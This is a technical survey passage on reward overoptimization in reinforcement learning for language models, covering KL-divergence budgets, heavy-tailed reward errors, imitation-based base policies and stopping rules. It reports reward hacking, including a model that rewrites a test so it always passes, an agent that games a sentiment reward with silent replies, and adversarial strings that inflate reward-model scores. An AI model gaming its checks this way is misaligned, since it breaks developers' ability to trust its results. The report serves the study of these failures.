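Average true reward barely changes under these policies. The policy in the middle row behaves like the base policy in 9,999 outputs out of 10,000, so if true reward ranges from 0 to 1, its average can change by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true reward has light tails, its average approaches the base level as the divergence goes to zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieved nothing. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what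 the one output in 10,000 does. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post presenting the same result, adds that average true reward could even fall without limit if true reward is heavy-tailed too.

The theorem also applies to language models, because the finished text determines the reward and a model with the right token-by-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts. The divergence stays below $\varepsilon$ even when summed over the whole text.

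A bounded score blocks the construction, because $t$ can't rise forever. For this case, *SAGE* (2026) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, outputs with nonzero reward have total probability $p$ under the base policy, and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, the best KL-penalized policy is within $(e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}-1)\,p$ of the base in total variation. With $p$ at one in a million and $R_{\max}/\lambda=5$, that is 0.00015. At this $p$, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, once $R_{\max}/\lambda$ reaches about 14, so a useful bound requires a strong penalty as well as a bounded score. Bounding the score can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no reason to take huge losses into account.

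Light tails aren't enough for a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. They think real errors violate the second condition. In one of their examples, true quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy adds noise with standard deviation 2 to outputs within one standard deviation of average and scores all others exactly. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet the top scores come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large positive noise. Selecting harder therefore leaves average quality in the ordinary range, whereas with independent noise it would grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with reward models whose scores probably had light tails.

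### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has seven billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the data were consistent with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions.

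Samples of this size can't show anything much rarer than one in 10,000, so they also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would use the same 13.35 nats far better. They therefore found no sign of the heavy-tailed failure in these reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

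In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign, which stretches the extremes without changing the ranking. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and measured gold reward with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. Under Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, a family that includes a relative of chi-squared and weighs large density ratios more heavily than KL does, it rose and levelled off. But all runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may be that a heavier penalty held those policies closer to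 the base.

The second experiment did not alter the reward model's scores. A policy learned to send raw token strings, including some that decode to nonsense, to an eight-billion-parameter reward model. With a KL penalty, the reward kept climbing and its upper tail grew heavier than a normal distribution's, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. So a reward model that looks well behaved on ordinary text can still give abnormal scores to strings found by intensive search.

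Readers of the forum post also objected that an optimizer would have to sample the extreme outputs during training to learn one of these policies, and that their enormous scores would stand out in the training record. The reply conceded the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a claim about whether observers could tell such a policy from the base. The remaining worry was that future methods might optimize well enough to exploit the reward in situations they never met in training, or might work in ways people can't inspect. Another reader asked what happens if error and true reward are both heavy-tailed. According to the reply, almost any combination of outcomes is then possible at any KL, unless one assumes something about how the two are related. The theorem therefore shows that a small KL doesn't rule out severe exploitation, but it doesn't predict that such exploitation will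 happen.

The objection about outliers is a good one for current training, where developers can log every score. It also makes the safety case depend on monitoring instead of the divergence budget.

### When the base policy imitates someone trustworthy

People often trust a base policy because it learned to imitate humans who wouldn't do the harmful thing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the humans it imitates.

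Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator to serve as the base policy makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{base})$ small, which means the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever the trusted agent does. It can still give some probability to things the trusted agent never does. Suppose the trusted agent never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 percent of the time. This adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence minimized in training. A new policy within 2 nats of the imitator can take the action 58 percent of the time, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$ is then infinite.

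The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability that a very careful imitator assigns to bad behaviour. The imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the agent it imitates and gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits.

1. Take any hypothesis about the trusted agent, and some event that has never happened so far. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the proxy reward.
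2. Since the event hasn't happened, the hypothesis and its variant have fitted the data equally well, so no amount of past data can separate them.
3. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, enough to describe the event, the reward function and a target value, plus a small constant. It therefore keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
4. Once the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that adopts this behaviour completely has a divergence of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats, however long it goes on.

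If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the whole switch adds at most 13.9 nats of divergence. More training data barely helps, because the event only has to be slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How worrying this is depends on $\Delta$, which nobody has measured. On its own, the theorem shows that a 10-nat budget admits the switch only if the extra description fits in about 14 bits, and a reward function plus a triggering event could easily take more. The result also requires an agent capable of working out the reward-maximizing behaviour and a setting where that behaviour is unacceptable. Real language models aren't Solomonoff inductors, so at most the general idea carries over to them, which is that a good imitator tends to leave some probability on simple behaviour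 even when the person it imitates would never behave that way.

Their experiment tests that idea. An agent writes the teacher's lines in a chat, and the language model Mixtral writes the student's. Each student reply earns the agent a reward from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. The base policy is also Mixtral, and the agent's architecture enforces a hard limit on total KL over a 256-token episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one episode. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With a limit of 10 nats, it learned this strategy only partially.

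GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they're right, the agent was farther from real teachers than from Mixtral, but they are guessing about the training data and did not measure it.

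Total variation would be a worse budget than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximizing ones, even if the base policy is the trusted agent itself. A KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

They also propose a fix, which is to use a "pessimistic" imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the agent has to ask a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the truth is among those hypotheses, a policy within $K$ nats of this imitator is also within $K$ nats of the trusted agent. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

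### Nats per output and nats per token

Most of the silent teacher's divergence came from the first few replies, and almost none came afterwards. Making the episodes longer without raising the total divergence budget therefore didn't reduce the share of empty replies. That share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token fell.

For a sequence of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it:

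$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

If the base policy produces an exploit once in 1,100 outputs, making the policy always produce it takes 7 nats of divergence. In a 1,000-token output, that averages 0.007 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a training chart and is within a per-token limit of 0.01. On a 10,000-token agent transcript, the same limit allows 100 nats, enough to make certain an exploit with a base probability of $10^{-43}$.

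Average divergence can be small even when behavior changes a lot, because training concentrates its changes in a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two versions gave nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 83 percent of positions under one training recipe and more than 98 percent under another. With the second recipe, inserting an average of 38 tokens from the trained model into each of the base model's answers raised accuracy on a competition exam from 8 percent to the trained model's 25 percent. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to 8 percent. These changes were improvements, but an exploit could depend on just as few tokens.

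Early tokens matter more because they influence every token after them. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this makes uniform per-token limits loose for long responses, and proposes a budget that accumulates along the output and weighs early positions more heavily. This budget limits the change in each update, but the same reasoning applies to the total distance from the base model.

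Cohen and colleagues advise measuring total divergence rather than divergence per token, and the worst-case bounds require this, although harmless changes of style also add to the total. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty on the sum gets stronger in proportion to length and can favour short answers. A budget calibrated on short outputs may therefore be too strict for long ones if it limits the total, and too loose if it is set per token.

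To use a divergence budget, readers need to know that the figure is a sum over a whole output (or a whole episode for an agent), how long those outputs were, and whether the limit applies to every prompt or to the average across prompts. A policy that diverges by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and by zero on the others has an average divergence of 0.1 nats.

The divergence should be measured, because a penalty in the code may not limit it. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the simplest KL estimate gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In their small test, the divergence rose under this penalty. Common token-level losses capture only part of the true gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that a sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's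 own divergence. The token-level version therefore penalizes a token too little when it leads to an exploit later in the sequence.

### Whether an optimizer finds the exploit

Training may not reach a harmful policy even if one provably exists within the budget. In the heavy-tailed table, the policies with the smallest divergence are also the hardest to find by sampling. The outputs behind the middle row have a base probability of about $10^{-15}$, so at a million samples per second the first one would take about 29 years to appear. Policy-gradient training can't reinforce outputs it never samples. An optimizer that searches token strings directly, or an agent that can work out how its reward is computed, doesn't have this limitation.

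*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a run that trained a model without a KL penalty against a judge with a known loophole. Only 5 of 76,800 sampled outputs used the loophole, and exploitation never became common in 300 steps. If the base policy's rate was similar, about 4 nats would have been enough to raise the exploit to half of all outputs. Chance also affects the outcome. Cohen and colleagues ran their 10-nat experiment four times and discarded one agent because it never learned to earn close to the others' reward.

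Sampling an exploit doesn't guarantee that it spreads. With a pass-or-fail proxy, exploits and honest solutions earn the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that exploits then make up the same share of accepted answers to each prompt under the exact KL-penalized optimum as under the base policy. If that share starts at 10 percent, it is 10 percent at every penalty strength. Real training can depart from this because all prompts share one set of weights, so what the model learns on one affects the others. Policy gradients can also stall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a mediocre output with a middling proxy score can keep the policy near it for a long time, which delays progress toward the proxy's maximum, whether that maximum is an exploit or a good answer.

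The budget imposes none of these obstacles, so a stronger optimizer or a different starting point can remove them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model learned to cheat on programming puzzles through reinforcement learning alone, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60 percent. A seven-billion-parameter model from the same family started cheating only after supervised fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, and its rate then reached about 96 percent as it rewrote the test to always pass.

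## Theory: stopping when proxy gain per unit of movement falls too low

A step or divergence budget sets the stopping point before training starts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a test to run during training. The test divides the latest gain in proxy reward by how far the policy moved to achieve it, and training stops when this ratio gets too low. The test applies to any two policies, whichever optimizer produced them, so it is probably the closest thing so far to an optimizer-independent stopping rule. But the developer has to supply a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards can differ.

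### Policies as points in a polytope

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent sees a state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy's occupancy measure, familiar from the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

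$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

A policy's expected total reward is $J_R(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R$, the sum of each entry of its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$ times the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and total reward rises at a constant rate as the occupancy measure moves in that direction. The occupancy measures of all policies fill a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

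Part of a reward function may not affect which policy is better. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every action raises every policy's total equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts by projecting the reward onto the directions in which policies can differ, and write the result as $M_\tau R$. The angle $\theta$ between the projected proxy and the projected true reward measures how much the two disagree, from 0 degrees, where they rank all policies identically, to 180 degrees, where they rank them in opposite orders.

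Suppose $\theta$ is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, moving in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. True reward also rises at first. Eventually the probability of some action drops to zero, and the path reaches a face and must follow it. The new direction is less aligned with the proxy and may point away from the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. True reward can fall along a face only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. This explains why overoptimization is common but not universal, and why it becomes more likely as training continues.

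### The stopping rule

Take any two policies $A$ and $B$, and call the proxy gain per unit of distance between them the slope. It equals $\|M_\tau R_1\|\cos\alpha$, where $R_1$ is the proxy and $\alpha$ is the angle between the proxy and the move from $A$ to $B$. The true reward is within $\theta$ of the proxy, so it could be as much as $\alpha+\theta$ away from the direction of the move. If that sum is more than 90 degrees, the move could lower true reward. Theorem 1 puts this as an exact condition. Some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy prefers $A$ to $B$ if and only if

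$$\frac{J_{R_1}(B)-J_{R_1}(A)}{\|\eta^B-\eta^A\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|M_\tau R_1\|.$$

Under the resulting stopping rule (Corollary 1), training stops at the first policy whose next move has a slope below the threshold. The largest possible slope is $\|M_\tau R_1\|$. The threshold is 17 percent of that maximum when $\theta$ is 10 degrees, 64 percent at 40 degrees, and 98 percent at 80 degrees.

If the slope never rises along the path, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If the slope goes up and down, the rule may stop the optimizer too soon, but no move it accepts can lower true reward, provided $\theta$ is large enough. The proof supports the corollary, but the preprint's pseudocode appears to reverse the comparison, since its loop continues only while the slope is at or below the threshold. The conference version, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024),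 has the same loop.

Only $\theta$ transfers between optimizers, because it depends on the two rewards and the environment. The rule uses it to set a separate stopping point for each optimizer, so no fixed step count or distance transfers.

### A one-state example

In an example constructed for this report, an agent chooses once among three actions, so its occupancy measure is the three action probabilities and the polytope is a triangle. The proxy rewards are $(1, 0, -1)$ and the true rewards are $(0.45, 0.55, -1)$. The angle between them is 33.3 degrees, and a cautious developer sets $\theta$ to 40 degrees. The proxy vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the threshold is $\sin(40°)\times 1.414=0.91$. Training starts from equal probabilities, where the true reward is 0.

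| Move | Proxy gain | Distance | Slope | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (⅔, ⅓, 0) | 0.667 | 0.471 | 1.41 | 0.483 |
| (⅔, ⅓, 0) to (1, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.71 | 0.450 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) straight to (1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.816 | 1.22 | 0.450 |

The first two rows are the path of steepest ascent. The first leg moves probability from the third action to the first, which raises both rewards. Once the third action has no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy is to take probability from the second action, which has the highest true reward. The slope of this second leg is below 0.91, so the rule stops training at the corner between the legs, where the true reward is 0.483.

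The last row shows an optimizer that jumps straight to the proxy's optimum. Its slope of 1.22 passes the test, and it ends at 0.450. The theorem still holds, because the final policy is better than the starting one. But the test compares only those two policies, so it doesn't show that a better one lay between them on the other path. An extra check three-quarters of the way along the first leg wouldn't help, because the jump from there to the end has a slope of 0.93, which also passes. Checking at short intervals would help, because at most one interval could span the corner before the rule stopped training.

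Among all true rewards within 40 degrees of the proxy and of the same length, the smallest gain also falls, from 0.51 at the corner to 0.39 at the proxy's optimum. The jump therefore still guarantees improvement over the start, but not the largest possible worst-case gain.

This matters for stronger optimizers, which may change the policy a lot between checks. A developer running gradient training can save more checkpoints, but a prompt search that replaces one prompt with a very different one may leave no intermediate policies to check. Mixing the old and new policies doesn't help, because every mixture lies on the straight line between them and gives the same slope.

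Karwowski and colleagues offer a second method that avoids the problem by changing what the optimizer maximizes. They split a policy's movement into a part along the proxy and a part perpendicular to it, and subtract $\tan\theta$ times the perpendicular part from the parallel part. The policy that maximizes this difference has the best worst-case true reward of any policy in the polytope, not only those on one path. In the three-action example, that policy is again (⅔, ⅓, 0), and an optimizer that fully maximizes the difference ends there whatever its step size. The developer still needs $\theta$ and the occupancy measures.

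### What the rule cost in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments small enough to solve exactly, with up to 512 states in the randomly generated ones. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second random reward, then blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing angles from the true reward. They trained on these with two methods, one that adds a bonus for choosing actions more randomly and one that makes actions with higher long-run value exponentially more likely. They ran each method at 27 levels of optimization pressure.

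True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and method, but in none of them when the stopping rule was used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rule used the actual angle between the two rewards, which nobody would know in practice, and the theorem already guarantees the result when the angle is correct. Karwowski and colleagues also checked for drops only at the 27 pressure levels, so they would have missed a dip between two levels.

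The more informative result is how much true reward the rule gave up. The ranges below cover the two training methods.

| Environment | Mean true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff the agent can slip off | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The rule raised true reward by 62 percent in the best case, but some runs lost almost everything. Losses were about the same for both training methods, which is mildly encouraging for transfer, although both are exact solvers and differ from each other much less than PPO does from best-of-n.

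The losses come from planning for the worst case. When the rule stops, continuing would lower at least one of the possible true rewards within the angle, but Karwowski and colleagues point out that most of the others would keep rising. Among runs that did have a drop, their fitted line predicts a loss of 39 percent when the drop is tiny. The predicted loss reaches zero only when the drop is about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The fit is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.23, but it suggests that the rule improves true reward on average only when overoptimization is severe.

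They also prove an upper limit on the shortfall from the best policy, but it can be very loose. In the three-action example with both rewards scaled to length 1, the limit is 1.02 and the actual shortfall is 0.05.

In a separate set of runs, true reward tended to peak earlier when the proxy was farther from it (correlation −0.34). A budget calibrated with one proxy may therefore stop training too late with a worse one, even if the optimizer and environment are the same.

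### Who supplies the angle

If the developer sets $\theta$ too high, the rule stops training early and gives up some reward, but if $\theta$ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In the three-action example, the second leg makes an angle of 60 degrees with the proxy, so the rule blocks it only if $\theta$ is above 30 degrees. An estimate of 29 degrees, about four degrees below the true angle, lets training continue to the proxy's optimum.

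No small default for $\theta$ is safe. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so without evidence about the proxy, $\theta$ should be close to 90 degrees, where the rule rejects almost every move. The angle is still sensible to estimate because it belongs to a family of distances called STARC metrics. *STARC* (2023) proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank policies similarly if and only if the distance between them under such a metric is small.

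Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of true reward. They also sketch a procedure in which training pauses whenever the slope gets too low, the developer collects better feedback, and the proxy and $\theta$ are updated before training resumes. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many rounds of feedback, as long as the feedback can eventually shrink $\theta$ to zero. For a developer with a limited grading budget, pausing for feedback may be a better use of the theorem than stopping permanently.

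A reader of the team's forum post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. When British officials paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the bounty became useless as a measure rather than slightly inaccurate. On this view, assuming the proxy is roughly right everywhere would miss the failures people worry about most.

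The angle $\theta$ can reflect such failures, although the objection is right about how developers would estimate it. The angle weights every action in every state equally, however rarely the base policy takes it, so a badly overrated exploit increases $\theta$ even if nobody has ever used it. In Wahi's five-output example, the correlation of 0.93 under the base policy corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, but the angle is 69 degrees when all five outputs count equally. Raising the rarest output's proxy score from 1 to 10 increases the angle to about 112 degrees, and the rule no longer has a usable threshold. A developer who judged the proxy by its record on ordinary outputs would set $\theta$ to about 22 degrees and get no protection from the rare ones.

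### Applying the rule to language models

The same equal weighting makes the original rule impractical for language models. If a model writes one reply to a prompt, its occupancy measure is its probability distribution over all possible replies, almost all of which it would never write.

Suppose there are a million possible replies, and the model uses 1,000 of them equally often. The proxy scores half of the replies in use at 1 and the other half at −1, and splits the remaining replies the same way. Training removes the 500 low-scoring replies in use and doubles the probability of the 500 high-scoring ones. Proxy reward rises by 1 and the policy moves a distance of 0.032, so the slope is about 32. The maximum slope is the length of the proxy vector, which is 1,000. The actual slope is only 3.2 percent of that, so the rule allows the move only if $\theta$ is below 1.8 degrees. This strictness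 makes sense because a true reward that reversed every score among the 1,000 replies in use would be only 3.6 degrees from the proxy. But real models choose among far more possible texts, and the rule would stop practically any training run at once.

The quantities are also hard to compute. Karwowski and colleagues say that developers could approximate occupancy measures from sampled runs, which may be noisy and take a lot of computation, or by solving a system of linear equations. They found that the exact projection $M_\tau$ took too much computation in environments with many states, and they designed a less demanding method but did not implement it. Another reader of the forum post doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent in the polytope. That doubt weakens the geometric explanation and the claim that the stopping rule gives the best worst case,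 but not Theorem 1, which makes no assumption about the path.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee, based on the correlation between proxy and true reward, that solves the weighting problem. It amounts to the same slope test with each output weighted by how often the base policy produces it. The correlation $r$ replaces $\cos\theta$, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ replaces $\sin\theta$, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence replaces ordinary distance. In the million-reply example, the move now passes for any positive correlation because the 999,000 unused replies have no weight.

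Their test compares the current policy with the base policy instead of the previous checkpoint, so it doesn't need closely spaced checks. It is a weaker test, though, because it shows only whether the policy is better than the base, not whether it has passed its peak. In the three-action example, where the two geometries coincide because the starting policy is uniform, the proxy's optimum passes this test even though true reward was higher at the corner.

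Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took the next step and trained policies to do well under the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. With $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\hat R$ again standing for the scaled changes in true and proxy reward since the base policy, their guarantee is

$$\Delta R\;\ge\; r\,\Delta\hat R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\Delta\hat R)^2}.$$

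The last square root is the part of the policy's movement perpendicular to the proxy. The ratio of the two coefficients is $\tan\theta$, so this is the second method of Karwowski and colleagues in the new geometry. When proxy reward has risen, the bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, but it guarantees at least as large an improvement.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the results depended heavily on how well occupancy was estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues had updated their occupancy-estimating network only a few times per round of training. Liu and colleagues found that the estimates were poor and that the policies still visited places the base policy never went. Training the network more thoroughly made such visits much rarer and improved worst-case reward. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such visits under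 any method, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had missed some. The sampling-error term in their bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many samples.

They had no principled way to choose $r$ either. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Because these values were picked for how well they worked in training and don't measure how good the proxies were, they can't support a guarantee about the true reward.

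Aouad and colleagues cite Karwowski and colleagues for the geometric explanation, but set a KL budget from the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. In their model, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ in true reward, however it is optimized. Here $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward. They recommend a budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons give about 5.7 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3. The formula has the advantage of using facts about the proxy's training data instead of an optimizer's past peak. But it caps only gains in true reward and doesn't limit losses, and developers would struggle to measure $p$, which is a modelling device.

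*EvalStop* (2026) ends training when scores on a separate downstream evaluation start to fall, without considering the worst case. In its simulations of shared training clusters, this worked better than watching the reward model's score, and it wrongly stopped only 1.5 percent of healthy runs. That is a much smaller loss than giving up 10 to 44 percent of true reward. But the method can catch only exploits that lower the evaluation score, and only after the score has started to fall.

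## Experiments: different optimizers compared at the same divergence

In theory, two optimizers can end up with very different true rewards at the same KL divergence. The main evidence on how much they differ in practice comes from Gao and colleagues, who ran best-of-n and PPO against the same reward models. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and to do the same damage.

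### A reward model in place of human judges

The policies were GPT-3 models that had learned to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. The gold reward model had six billion parameters. The researchers created 100,000 comparisons by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and labeling the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones barely beat chance at predicting the labels, so the researchers left them out.

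They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples. They tracked the gold score, which starts at 0 for the unoptimized policy and is measured in standard deviations.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge. They list this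 as their main limitation, because the experiment can't measure overoptimization caused by differences between the gold model and what people want.

### Two curves and their peaks

The fitted curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, as the measure of distance. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),$$

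and for PPO it follows

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{PPO}}-\beta_{\text{PPO}}\log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They tested the PPO formula less strictly, by fitting the low-divergence part of each run and extrapolating to the rest, which they had already seen when they chose the formula.

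They interpret the two coefficients as different ways a proxy can fail. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every proxy gain would be real, or one half if the reward and the noise had equal variances. Optimizing harder would then never reduce the true reward. Since gold reward did fall, such noise can't be the full explanation. They attribute the fall, and the $\beta$ term, mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

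The peaks follow from setting each derivative to zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha_{\text{bon}}-2\beta_{\text{bon}}d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},$$

and the gold reward there is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/(4\beta_{\text{bon}})$. (A figure caption in the preprint gives $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum occurs.) For PPO,

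$$\alpha_{\text{PPO}}-\beta_{\text{PPO}}\log d-\beta_{\text{PPO}}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{PPO}}}{\beta_{\text{PPO}}}-1\right),$$

and the gold reward there is $\beta_{\text{PPO}}\,d^*$.

A developer who knows where best-of-n peaks might hope to convert that figure into a PPO budget by multiplying by some constant. Squaring the two distances and dividing gives the factor this would take:

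$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{PPO}}}{\mathrm{KL}^*_{\text{bon}}}=\left(\frac{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}\right)^2\exp\!\left(\frac{2\alpha_{\text{PPO}}}{\beta_{\text{PPO}}}-2\right).$$

The factor depends on all four coefficients, so it changes whenever the proxy does. The table below uses made-up coefficients, with $\alpha=0.8$ for best-of-n and $\alpha=0.5$ for PPO. For simplicity, both methods have the same $\beta$ for a given proxy, and $\beta$ is lower for the better proxy.

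| | Weaker proxy, $\beta=0.20$ | Better proxy, $\beta=0.16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n peak | 4.0 nats | 6.25 nats |
| PPO peak | 20.1 nats | 70.1 nats |
| PPO peak divided by best-of-n peak | 5.0 | 11.2 |

A 20 percent drop in $\beta$ more than doubles the exchange rate. The coefficients in the real experiments also changed with the proxy. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across proxy sizes while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the predicted peak moves outward exponentially in $1/\beta$. To convert a budget from one method to the other, a developer would need both methods' coefficients for the proxy in question, and those coefficients already determine both peaks.

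The curves also differ in shape after the peak, whatever the coefficients. At twice its peak divergence, best-of-n keeps 83 percent of its best gain and PPO keeps 92 percent. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for PPO. A budget that is somewhat too large therefore loses a smaller share of the gain with PPO.

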